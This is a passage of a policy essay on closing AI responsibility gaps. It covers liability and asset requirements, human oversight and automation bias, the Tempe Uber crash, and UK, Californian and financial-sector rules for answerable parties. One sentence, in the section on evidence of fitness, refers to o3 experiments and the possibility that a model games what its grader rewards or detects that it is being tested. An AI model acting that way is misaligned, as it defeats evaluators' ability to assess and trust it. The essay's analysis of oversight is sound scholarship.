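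### Why assets matter

List would require an AI system or its representatives to have enough money to pay for the harm they might do. This compensates victims and affects how careful a firm is beforehand.

Suppose a firm runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £50 million loss. The expected loss is £50,000 a year. The firm could halve the risk for £20,000 a year. This would reduce the expected loss by £25,000 a year, so the precaution is worth more than it costs.

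Now suppose the firm has only £10 million and has to pay for any harm it causes. It can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is £10,000 a year. The precaution would save it just £5,000, so a firm that cares only about money will skip it.

| What the firm has to lose | Its own expected loss per year | What the precaution saves it | Does it spend the £20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £10,000 | £5,000 | No |
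| £40 million | £40,000 | £20,000 | It makes no difference |
| £50 million | £50,000 | £25,000 | Yes |

The precaution pays for itself only if the firm has more than £40 million at risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. O'Keefe and colleagues give it as one reason not to rely only on penalties after the event.

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem without requiring every firm to be rich. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, full cover would cost £50,000 without the precaution and £25,000 with it. The firm would then spend £20,000 on the precaution to save £25,000 in premiums. But this works only if the insurer can see which firms take the precaution. If every firm pays the same premium, none saves anything on it by being careful. The insurance also has to be compulsory, because few firms would choose to pay £50,000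 to remove a risk that costs them £10,000.

A firm fit to be held responsible would have another reason to take the precaution, which is that it might otherwise hurt people. The asset requirement guards against firms that could act on that reason but don't.

The chatbot company Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, shows that the risk of running out of money is real. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, several families had sued it, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its lack of cash on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". People who sue a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left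 with its other creditors, unless insurance covers their claims. The bankruptcy doesn't prove the families' claims, or that the company took too little care because it had too little to lose.

### Is the test too demanding?

One of Da Silva's objections to List's AI proposal, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, is that moral AI may prove impossible to build and that society would lose too much by waiting for it. Human doctors often misdiagnose and injure patients. If a medical system that isn't a moral agent does better, regulators could check its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous, without needing to ask whether it understands right and wrong.

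List can reply that a useful machine that isn't a moral agent may still operate if somebody accepts liability for it, which is how the hospital's system would get its licence. The objection would be decisive if moral agency were the only way to get permission.

The objection does raise a doubt about what the moral test adds. A regulator that wants fewer deaths should measure deaths. Patients are better off with a system that ranks them very well without any moral understanding than with one that reasons carefully about fairness but gets the medicine wrong. List's best answer is probably that regulators can measure performance only in situations they have anticipated, and that moral judgment is most useful in situations they haven't anticipated. That answer is stronger for a self-driving car or a general-purpose agent than for a system that only ranks patients.

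### Is it fair to transfer liability?

Da Silva also considers the transfer itself unjust, particularly when the machine benefits everyone. A responsibility gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, yet the transfer makes somebody fully liable, which Da Silva thinks creates "too much responsibility". List compares the arrangement with strict liability in the food industry, but an autonomous weapon could do far more damage than a batch of bad food.

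The comparison with companies may not help either. A company consists of its members, and some of them have agreed to answer for it. Da Silva argues that nobody has that relation to a machine. The programmers lose contact with a learning system once it is on the market, and the hospital that buys it can't follow every change.

List can answer that under strict liability, the hospital pays for a risk it chose to run, without being accused of anything. It remains free to decide that the system isn't worth the cost. The arrangement seems fair if the party that pays also gets the benefit and knows the terms in advance.

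Liability is less fair if a stronger party can push it onto a weaker one. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the RISE Act, a US Senate bill that would protect AI developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish details of how the products work and fail. The professionals would be legally responsible for any harm. A doctor who can't inspect the model and whose employer requires her to use it has not chosen the risk the way a company does.

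Da Silva anticipates the reply about consent and answers that there must still be a suitable person to accept the role. The most plausible arrangement is for a company to answer for its products, but ordinary corporate responsibility would cover that, so AI needs no special rule. List could accept most of this, but his proposal would still add the requirement that the company be named, and able to pay, before the system starts operating.

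A more serious problem arises if the law is stricter with machines than with people. Suppose each wrongful-death claim costs the hospital £1 million. When doctors ranked the patients, six a year died from wrong rankings, but the hospital paid only if a doctor had been negligent. If one of those six deaths involved negligence, it paid £1 million a year. Only two patients a year die from the system's wrong rankings, but under strict liability the hospital pays for both. Going back to the doctors would save the hospital £1 million a year, but four more patients would die each year.

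The obvious remedy is to make the hospital pay for every death from a wrong ranking, whether the doctors or the system made it. The doctors would then cost the hospital £6 million a year and the system £2 million. So the example supports Da Silva's worry about applying strict liability only to AI, but it doesn't show that transferring liability is always a mistake.

### Would a compensation fund be enough?

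Da Silva's final objection is that victims can be compensated without making a blameless party liable. For example, a no-fault insurance scheme could pay everyone harmed by medical AI. Da Silva grants that such a scheme might not work everywhere, but argues that one good example is enough to show that List's rule shouldn't cover all high-stakes settings.

Such schemes exist for other risks. Haykel cites the US programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Victims get their money faster because they don't have to find out who in a long chain of suppliers was at fault. But firms may take less care if a common fund pays for their mistakes. The administrators also lack good data on how often AI agents cause harm, so they may set contributions too high or too low. If joining is voluntary, the safest firms may stay out to avoid paying for the others.

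In the earlier example, a firm's financial reason to take the precaution depends on how the fund sets contributions. If every firm pays the fund £50,000 a year, the precaution costs £20,000 and saves a firm nothing. If careful firms pay £25,000 less, they have a reason to buy it. A fund that adjusts its charges this way works much like the insurance List would require.

A fund could also pay first and look for a responsible party later. Haykel describes the US fund for oil spills, which can compensate victims when the polluter can't or won't pay and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. In the hospital case, the family would get its money quickly, and a careless developer would still have to repay the fund.

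Da Silva is right that compensation doesn't require List's arrangement. But a fund doesn't control the ranking system, so it can't stop the system or answer the daughter who asks why her mother had to wait. List's rule would be more useful if it required someone who can do both, and let either that party or a fund pay.

### What evidence would show fitness?

List notes that many organisations have compliance departments and ethics committees. These are easy to inspect, but a company can have both and still ignore them. A regulator would learn more from how the company handled particular warnings. Before the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, an inspector could have learned how the ferry company treated safety concerns by reading the captain's request for a warning light and the manager's joking reply.

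An inspector could also send a well-founded complaint through the ordinary channels, without revealing who sent it, and track what happens to it. If it reaches someone who can change the practice, and that person either changes it or gives a good reason not to, the company has shown that it can respond to reasons. A company that expected the test might handle all complaints better for a while, which would also be a benefit.

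An inspector could check that an AI system's decision changes when morally relevant facts change and stays the same when irrelevant ones do. The system would also have to act on its judgment when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Given the o3 experiments, inspectors should vary the information the model has about what its grader rewards, and allow for the possibility that it may detect the test.

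Detecting rare errors requires very large tests. The hospital's system makes two fatal mistakes a year among 10,000 patients, or 1 in every 5,000 cases. To be 95% confident that a new system does better, an inspector would need about 15,000 test cases with no fatal mistakes, which is as many patients as the hospital sees in a year and a half. If the system changed its scoring rule during that time, the result would no longer apply to the system in use.

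The choice of assessor also matters, because a developer that assesses its own system has an obvious reason to pass it. Haykel discusses a California bill under which the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits. The certifiers would need paying clients, so they might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could remove a bad certifier, but might not have the expertise to recognise one. New AI capabilities could also make an audit out of date within weeks.

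A public regulator wouldn't depend on the firms for business, but it would have to compete with them to hire people who understand the systems. It would also need access to the systems and to logs that the firms can't alter.

If a regulator wrongly decides that a machine is unfit, the firm has to pay for someone to answer for it. Wrongly deciding that it is fit is more serious, because the firm may then be able to operate it without anyone answering for it, leaving victims with a machine that can neither deserve their blame nor explain itself. Firms would have a financial reason to present their machines as moral agents. List's wording would allow a regulator to demand both a fit machine and a liable representative, which would be sensible until the evidence of fitness is much better.

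## Does putting a human in charge close the gap?

A regulator could require a doctor to approve every ranking before it takes effect. If a bad ranking then killed a patient, an inquiry could at least name the doctor who approved it. Whether she deserved blame would depend on what she could have known and done about it.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the demand for "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer one by adapting a theory of when people control their own actions. They set two necessary conditions:

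1. Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
2. Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly in photographs. It was responding to snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A ranking system could also do well for months by responding to something that often accompanies urgent illness, such as arriving by ambulance.

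The reasons a system should respond to needn't be its operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if the person in it is in a hurry. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't spare civilians, to gain an advantage, has meaningful control of it and is to blame for the deaths.

Tracing requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts that she is responsible but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this leaves a responsibility gap even if nobody means to misuse the weapon.

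### Three hundred approvals a shift

Suppose the hospital's system reorders the list whenever a patient arrives or a test result comes in, and the doctor on duty must approve 300 rankings in an eight-hour shift. She would have 96 seconds for each if she did nothing else, and 12 seconds if her own patients left her only an hour for the task.

This arrangement fails the tracking test for the woman with the headache. The system no longer responded properly to blood thinners combined with a sudden headache, so the doctor had to notice the danger herself. She would have needed to read the notes, and she can't do that in 12 seconds. If the list would have been the same without her, her approval added nothing to anyone's control. A defender of the system could answer that tracking requires only reasonable reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how much is reasonable, because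 that depends on the system's purpose.

The arrangement probably fails the tracing test too. The doctor knows that a bereaved family will want answers from her, but she doesn't know that the system changed its scoring rule last night. The developer's engineers know that the rule changes, but they assume a doctor will catch any mistakes. Better training and a daily notice of changes could fix this. Even then, tracing would show only that someone was in a position to understand the system. The doctor could understand it well, work as carefully as the time allowed, and still miss the mistake in the ranking.

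Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a duty that applies before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he may have to do, and designers should make such checks possible. Similarly, a doctor who realises that she can't read the notes should report it. If the board then leaves the workload unchanged, it is to blame for relying on a safeguard it knew didn't work. A useless human check can therefore create blame where there was none before, mainly for the board.

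Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that partial or indirect control is enough for blame, so there is no culpability gap. On this view, the greater danger is that people who rely heavily on a machine stop seeing the results as their own. If the daughter asks about the 212th ranking of the night, the doctor may not remember approving it.

### Moral crumple zones

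Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Unlike the car's crumple zone, the moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor because they thought it held too much water. No instrument showed the water level directly, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

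Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover. Two of the three had flown mostly on highly automated aircraft, which gave them little practice for such an emergency. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

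Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press reported a computer error, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. Crumple zones, where operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, are more likely just after a highly publicised accident, when people want an explanation quickly.

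A crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. If the public blames a doctor who had 12 seconds to decide, somebody may seem to have answered for the death, even if nobody deserves blame. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster relief, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless organisations decide explicitly who answers for what.

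### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

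The car's software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take control. Even then, the car would brake at full force only if that could prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

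Vasquez looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records showed that her phone was streaming a video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB, which doesn't assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little to prevent "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had the means to check whether its operators were paying attention but didn't use them properly.

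Uber and Vasquez faced very different legal outcomes. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from a neighbouring county took the case. She found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and her letter gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that the show was playing on a different phone.

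Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death by doing the job she had agreed to do, so if the NTSB is right about the video, she deserved some blame. But a company that leaves someone alone to watch a car that nearly always drives well should expect that person's attention to wander, so Uber was at fault too. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, which looks more like a failure to hold a responsible company to account than a true responsibility gap.

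### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Researchers have tested whether more conscientious people, such as doctors, do better. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to check AI-drafted replies to 18 patients. Four drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of them failed to address the errors properly. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

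If the hospital's doctors caught a third of the fatal rankings, deaths would fall from two a year to about 1.3. But they would probably catch fewer, because fatal rankings would be so rare. With three shifts a day, the doctors would approve about 330,000 rankings a year, of which perhaps two would be fatal. A doctor who worked 200 shifts a year would see one about every three years.

Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which doctors with such training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. One group saw correct advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The trial compared good advice with bad advice,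 so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

Experience helps more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 46%.

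Other evidence suggests the experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were probably trying to finish quickly. A doctor cares much more about getting the answer right, but she also has to hurry if she has 12 seconds for each ranking.

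### What makes people better at it?

Showing people the machine's reasoning may not improve their decisions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, doctors who had seen a misleading answer from the model did no better after reading its reasoning, although the estimates were very imprecise.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people record their own judgment before they see the machine's output, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, limiting their workload and auditing a sample of their approvals. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos supports the first recommendation. People followed wrong advice less often when the software made them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it simply explained its advice, but they liked the most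 effective designs least.

Accountability can also help. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of this kind. This is a reason to make overseers accountable even if they won't deserve blame for everything they miss, but accountability helps only if they have time to check. A doctor who took two minutes to rank each patient herself would need ten hours to cover the rankings from an eight-hour shift.

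The hospital could instead send her only the rankings the system is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested something similar with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance, and they adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time. The method would also have missed the woman with the headache if the system had been confident about her ranking.

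### Can someone volunteer to be responsible?

If oversight can't guarantee that anyone deserves blame, perhaps somebody could agree to take it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A commander of high standing would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon did, even if this agreement were her only connection to the act. They call it a "blank check" and see it as a burden she accepts in return for the prestige of her office.

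Suppose the commander takes every precaution and the weapon still bombs surrendering soldiers. Her agreement to accept responsibility, like List's transfer of liability, doesn't make her deserve blame, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime. The agreement could still prevent deaths, because the commander would have a strong reason to refuse a weapon she didn't trust. And if she signed without finding out what the weapon could do, she would deserve blame for that recklessness.

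Maximilian Kiener rejects the blank check in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He thinks people can choose to make themselves answerable for what an AI system does, but can't choose to make themselves open to blame and punishment for it. They become answerable just by saying so, as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it, and they can do it before or after the harm. If the head of the emergency department told the dead woman's daughter, "I will answer for the ranking," the daughter could then demand an explanation from her.

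This assigns accountability, which is all Kiener claims it does. It would give the daughter something valuable, but only if somebody volunteered and had an explanation. If nobody could work out why the scoring rule had changed, the head of department could promise to replace the system but couldn't explain the ranking.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for harm done by the systems they build, even when they aren't to blame, because they are "morally entangled" with those systems. Their position is much like that of parents who apologise for a window their teenager broke. Here too, nobody comes to deserve blame for the death, but a developer who refused to speak to the family would deserve blame for refusing. It is less clear whether the entanglement extends to, for instance, an engineer who wrote one small part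 of the software and left the company years ago.

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant dispute the assumption that AI is special because people lack knowledge and control of what it does. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people often have limited insight into their own actions and limited control over them. They favour theories that justify holding people responsible on the grounds that having to answer to others helps them become better agents. They are more worried about an imbalance in vulnerability, because a machine isn't exposed to the anger and disappointment that people face when they answer to those they have harmed.

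On this kind of theory, blaming the doctor could be appropriate if it made her more careful. But like Pettit's developmental reason for blaming companies, this wouldn't show that she deserved it. The theory also gives little reason to blame her in particular, because blame won't give her more than 12 seconds for each ranking, whereas the board could change the workload if the family's anger reached it.

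### Autonomous weapons

In November 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. These principles, which aren't legally binding, rule out the excuse that the machine made the decision. But in practice they can only assign accountability, because such a declaration can't make an officer who acted carefully deserve blame.

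They also leave open how much control people must have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a dispute over this. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders could do this well without much better training. Commanders would have to judge whether the weapon could operate within the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether they could switch it off in time.

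Asaro's rule is weak in a different way, because an officer who had to approve 300 targets a day could comply with it without really judging any of them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out more generally that a person's involvement doesn't guarantee that she is effective, particularly when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. A useful rule would therefore have to cover how much time and information officers get, as well as their presence.

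On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments didn't decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

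## Which laws already require an answerable party before a system operates?

The UN principles on autonomous weapons are not binding, but some civilian laws already forbid a firm or machine from operating until a named party has agreed to answer for it. These laws resemble List's licensing proposal. They differ in who must answer, what that party must prove beforehand and whether it must be able to pay.

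### Britain's self-driving entities

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. A car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail everywhere else, so each authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the vehicle may drive itself.

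Every authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", whose name appears in a public register. This entity has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test. It should be of good repute and good financial standing, and capable of carrying out its duties competently.

Ministers still have to decide what counts as proof. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), which asked the public for evidence, lists some possibilities:

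- **Repute:** criminal convictions, disciplinary action by professional bodies or regulators, and references. Bus and lorry operators in Britain already face a test of this kind.
- **Financial standing:** past bankruptcies, outstanding debts, audited accounts and credit ratings.
- **Competence:** a record of complying with regulators, and perhaps a written safety management system that sets out who is responsible for what.

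The entity would need enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties or redress. It might show this with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance. Victims would normally get compensation from the vehicle's insurer first. The financial test is partly about safety, because a bankrupt developer could leave thousands of cars on the road with nobody to fix their software.

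The vehicle must also meet a standard. Parliament required principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, proposes that vehicles need only match such drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low. The department answers that it is already higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

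It also cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The department takes this as evidence that the cars are safer than an average driver, but that doesn't show how they compare with a careful one.

### When the car breaks the law

Suppose an authorised car drives through a red light and knocks a cyclist off her bike. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence had a person been in control. List's definition of a responsibility gap includes a similar comparison with a human. Under the Act, however, the regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so nobody has to work out what the car believed about the light.

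The government can then order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate the cyclist or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the car's authorisation. These measures don't require anyone to have been careless, so they make the entity accountable and liable without showing that it deserves blame.

The heaviest punishments are for misleading the regulator. An entity that gives false safety information, or withholds required information, commits a crime unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to fourteen years if accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

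The government may require the company to nominate a person, with her consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, the nominated person is also guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager is also guilty if he agreed to the offence or connived in it. These rules would make it harder for a company to divide up its paperwork so that nobody is to blame for a false safety report.

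### The driving seat

Some authorised cars will need a person who can take over. While the car drives itself, this "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for how it drives. She must still be awake, sober and licensed, but the Department for Transport expects she will be able to take her eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen.

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, would not have had this immunity. Her job was to watch the road, and a car that needs watching doesn't count as driving itself under British law.

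The user loses her immunity and becomes responsible for the driving if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so in time. The Act sets no fixed period. For comparison, a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds. But the car must cope safely if she fails to respond. If it breaches that requirement by swerving into another lane, for instance, she keeps her immunity for the swerve.

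This is fairer than blaming whoever is in the seat, though ten seconds may not be enough for someone absorbed in a film. If the period is too short, the user could still become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Other cars will have no user-in-charge, and some will carry nobody. For these, the government can create a system of licensed operators, who would have to detect and respond to problems during a journey. An operator would face the same tests of repute, financial standing and competence as a self-driving entity, and one company could be both. The operator might pay another firm to maintain the cars or staff a remote control room, but the Department for Transport says the operator would keep ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing journeys.

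Two answerable companies could each blame the other, and Parliament partly prevented this. If a driverless van breaks a traffic law, the self-driving entity escapes the penalties for that infraction only if the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the whole cause. If the operator skipped an inspection but a software error also contributed, the entity can't avoid a penalty by blaming the operator.

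### Britain's rules in practice

The government can't authorise any vehicle until both houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. It published a draft in June 2026 and consulted on it until September, so Britain still had no self-driving entities that autumn, despite its detailed law on them. According to the law firm CMS's article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

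A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened on 15 May 2026. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, had promised in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) that their safety would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced". But the section on civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules did not come into force with the rest, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

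London's first self-driving taxi service didn't use the scheme. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, with a licensed driver in every car. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible even while the software drives. When the service began, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

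Operators also need local consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants the permits but can't issue one for London unless Transport for London (TfL) agrees. In October TfL had still not published guidance on how it would decide. The committee had heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill in a car with no driver. A company could have sound accounts and a good road safety record and still lack such a plan.

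### California's notices to manufacturers

California allowed driverless cars on its roads before deciding who should get their traffic tickets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and stopped it. There was nobody inside to ticket, and the department said its ticket books had no option for a robot. The officers told the company about the mistake and let the car go.

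A law that took effect in July 2026 allows the police to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The notice isn't a fine, but the manufacturer must report it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit. The British government will be able to impose a penalty for a single infraction, whereas the effect of a Californian notice depends on the DMV's response.

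A manufacturer must also show that it has $5 million in insurance, a bond or its own funds before it tests cars on public roads. This is easy to check, but $5 million is a small sum for a company with thousands of cars, and having it is little evidence of how the company behaves.

The permit gives the state more power than the notice does. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it only video from before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in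 December 2024.

Nobody could tell from Cruise's insurance how the company would behave after a serious crash. It would be more useful to check whether an applicant had ever misled regulators anywhere in the world, which is one of the Department for Transport's suggestions for assessing the repute of British operators.

### Senior managers in finance

Britain has had more experience making people answerable in finance. After the 2008 banking crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". This is Pettit's worry about organisations in which everyone has an excuse. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

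A person can't take one of the top jobs until a regulator has approved her as "fit and proper". The regulator and the firm assess her honesty, reputation, competence and personal finances. The firm must also submit a statement of the job's responsibilities. For less senior staff who could do serious harm, the firm makes the assessment itself and repeats it every year.

When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish her if she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this idea in 2016, so the regulator has to prove they didn't. A careful manager therefore has a defence even if her department causes a disaster.

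The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, shows how this works for a computer system. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Some problems lasted until December. A sister company had built the platform and told TSB it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that it was ready. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

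Abarca's job was to find out whether the supplier was ready, and he had relied too much on its assurances. Nobody had to show that he could have predicted each fault. If the hospital had a manager with a similar statement of responsibilities, she would be to blame for accepting the developer's word without checking it, but if she had checked everything she reasonably could, she would not be to blame for the woman's death.

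In the other well-known early case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Regulators fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime in its first seven years. The low number could mean that managers have become more careful, or that misconduct is hard to prove against them.

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved people's behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. In July 2025 the government proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden.

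The Financial Conduct Authority expects existing senior managers to answer for the use of AI in their areas. For example, the head of operations would answer for the technology and the head of risk for the dangers it creates. Regulators have not created a separate senior manager role for AI, but the Prudential Regulation Authority requires some larger banks to name a senior manager responsible for the risks of their models, which can include AI models. In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, how well managers must understand and check AI systems to meet their duties. Without such guidance, it is hard to say what "reasonable steps" are for a system that even its developer can't fully explain.

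### High-risk AI in the European Union

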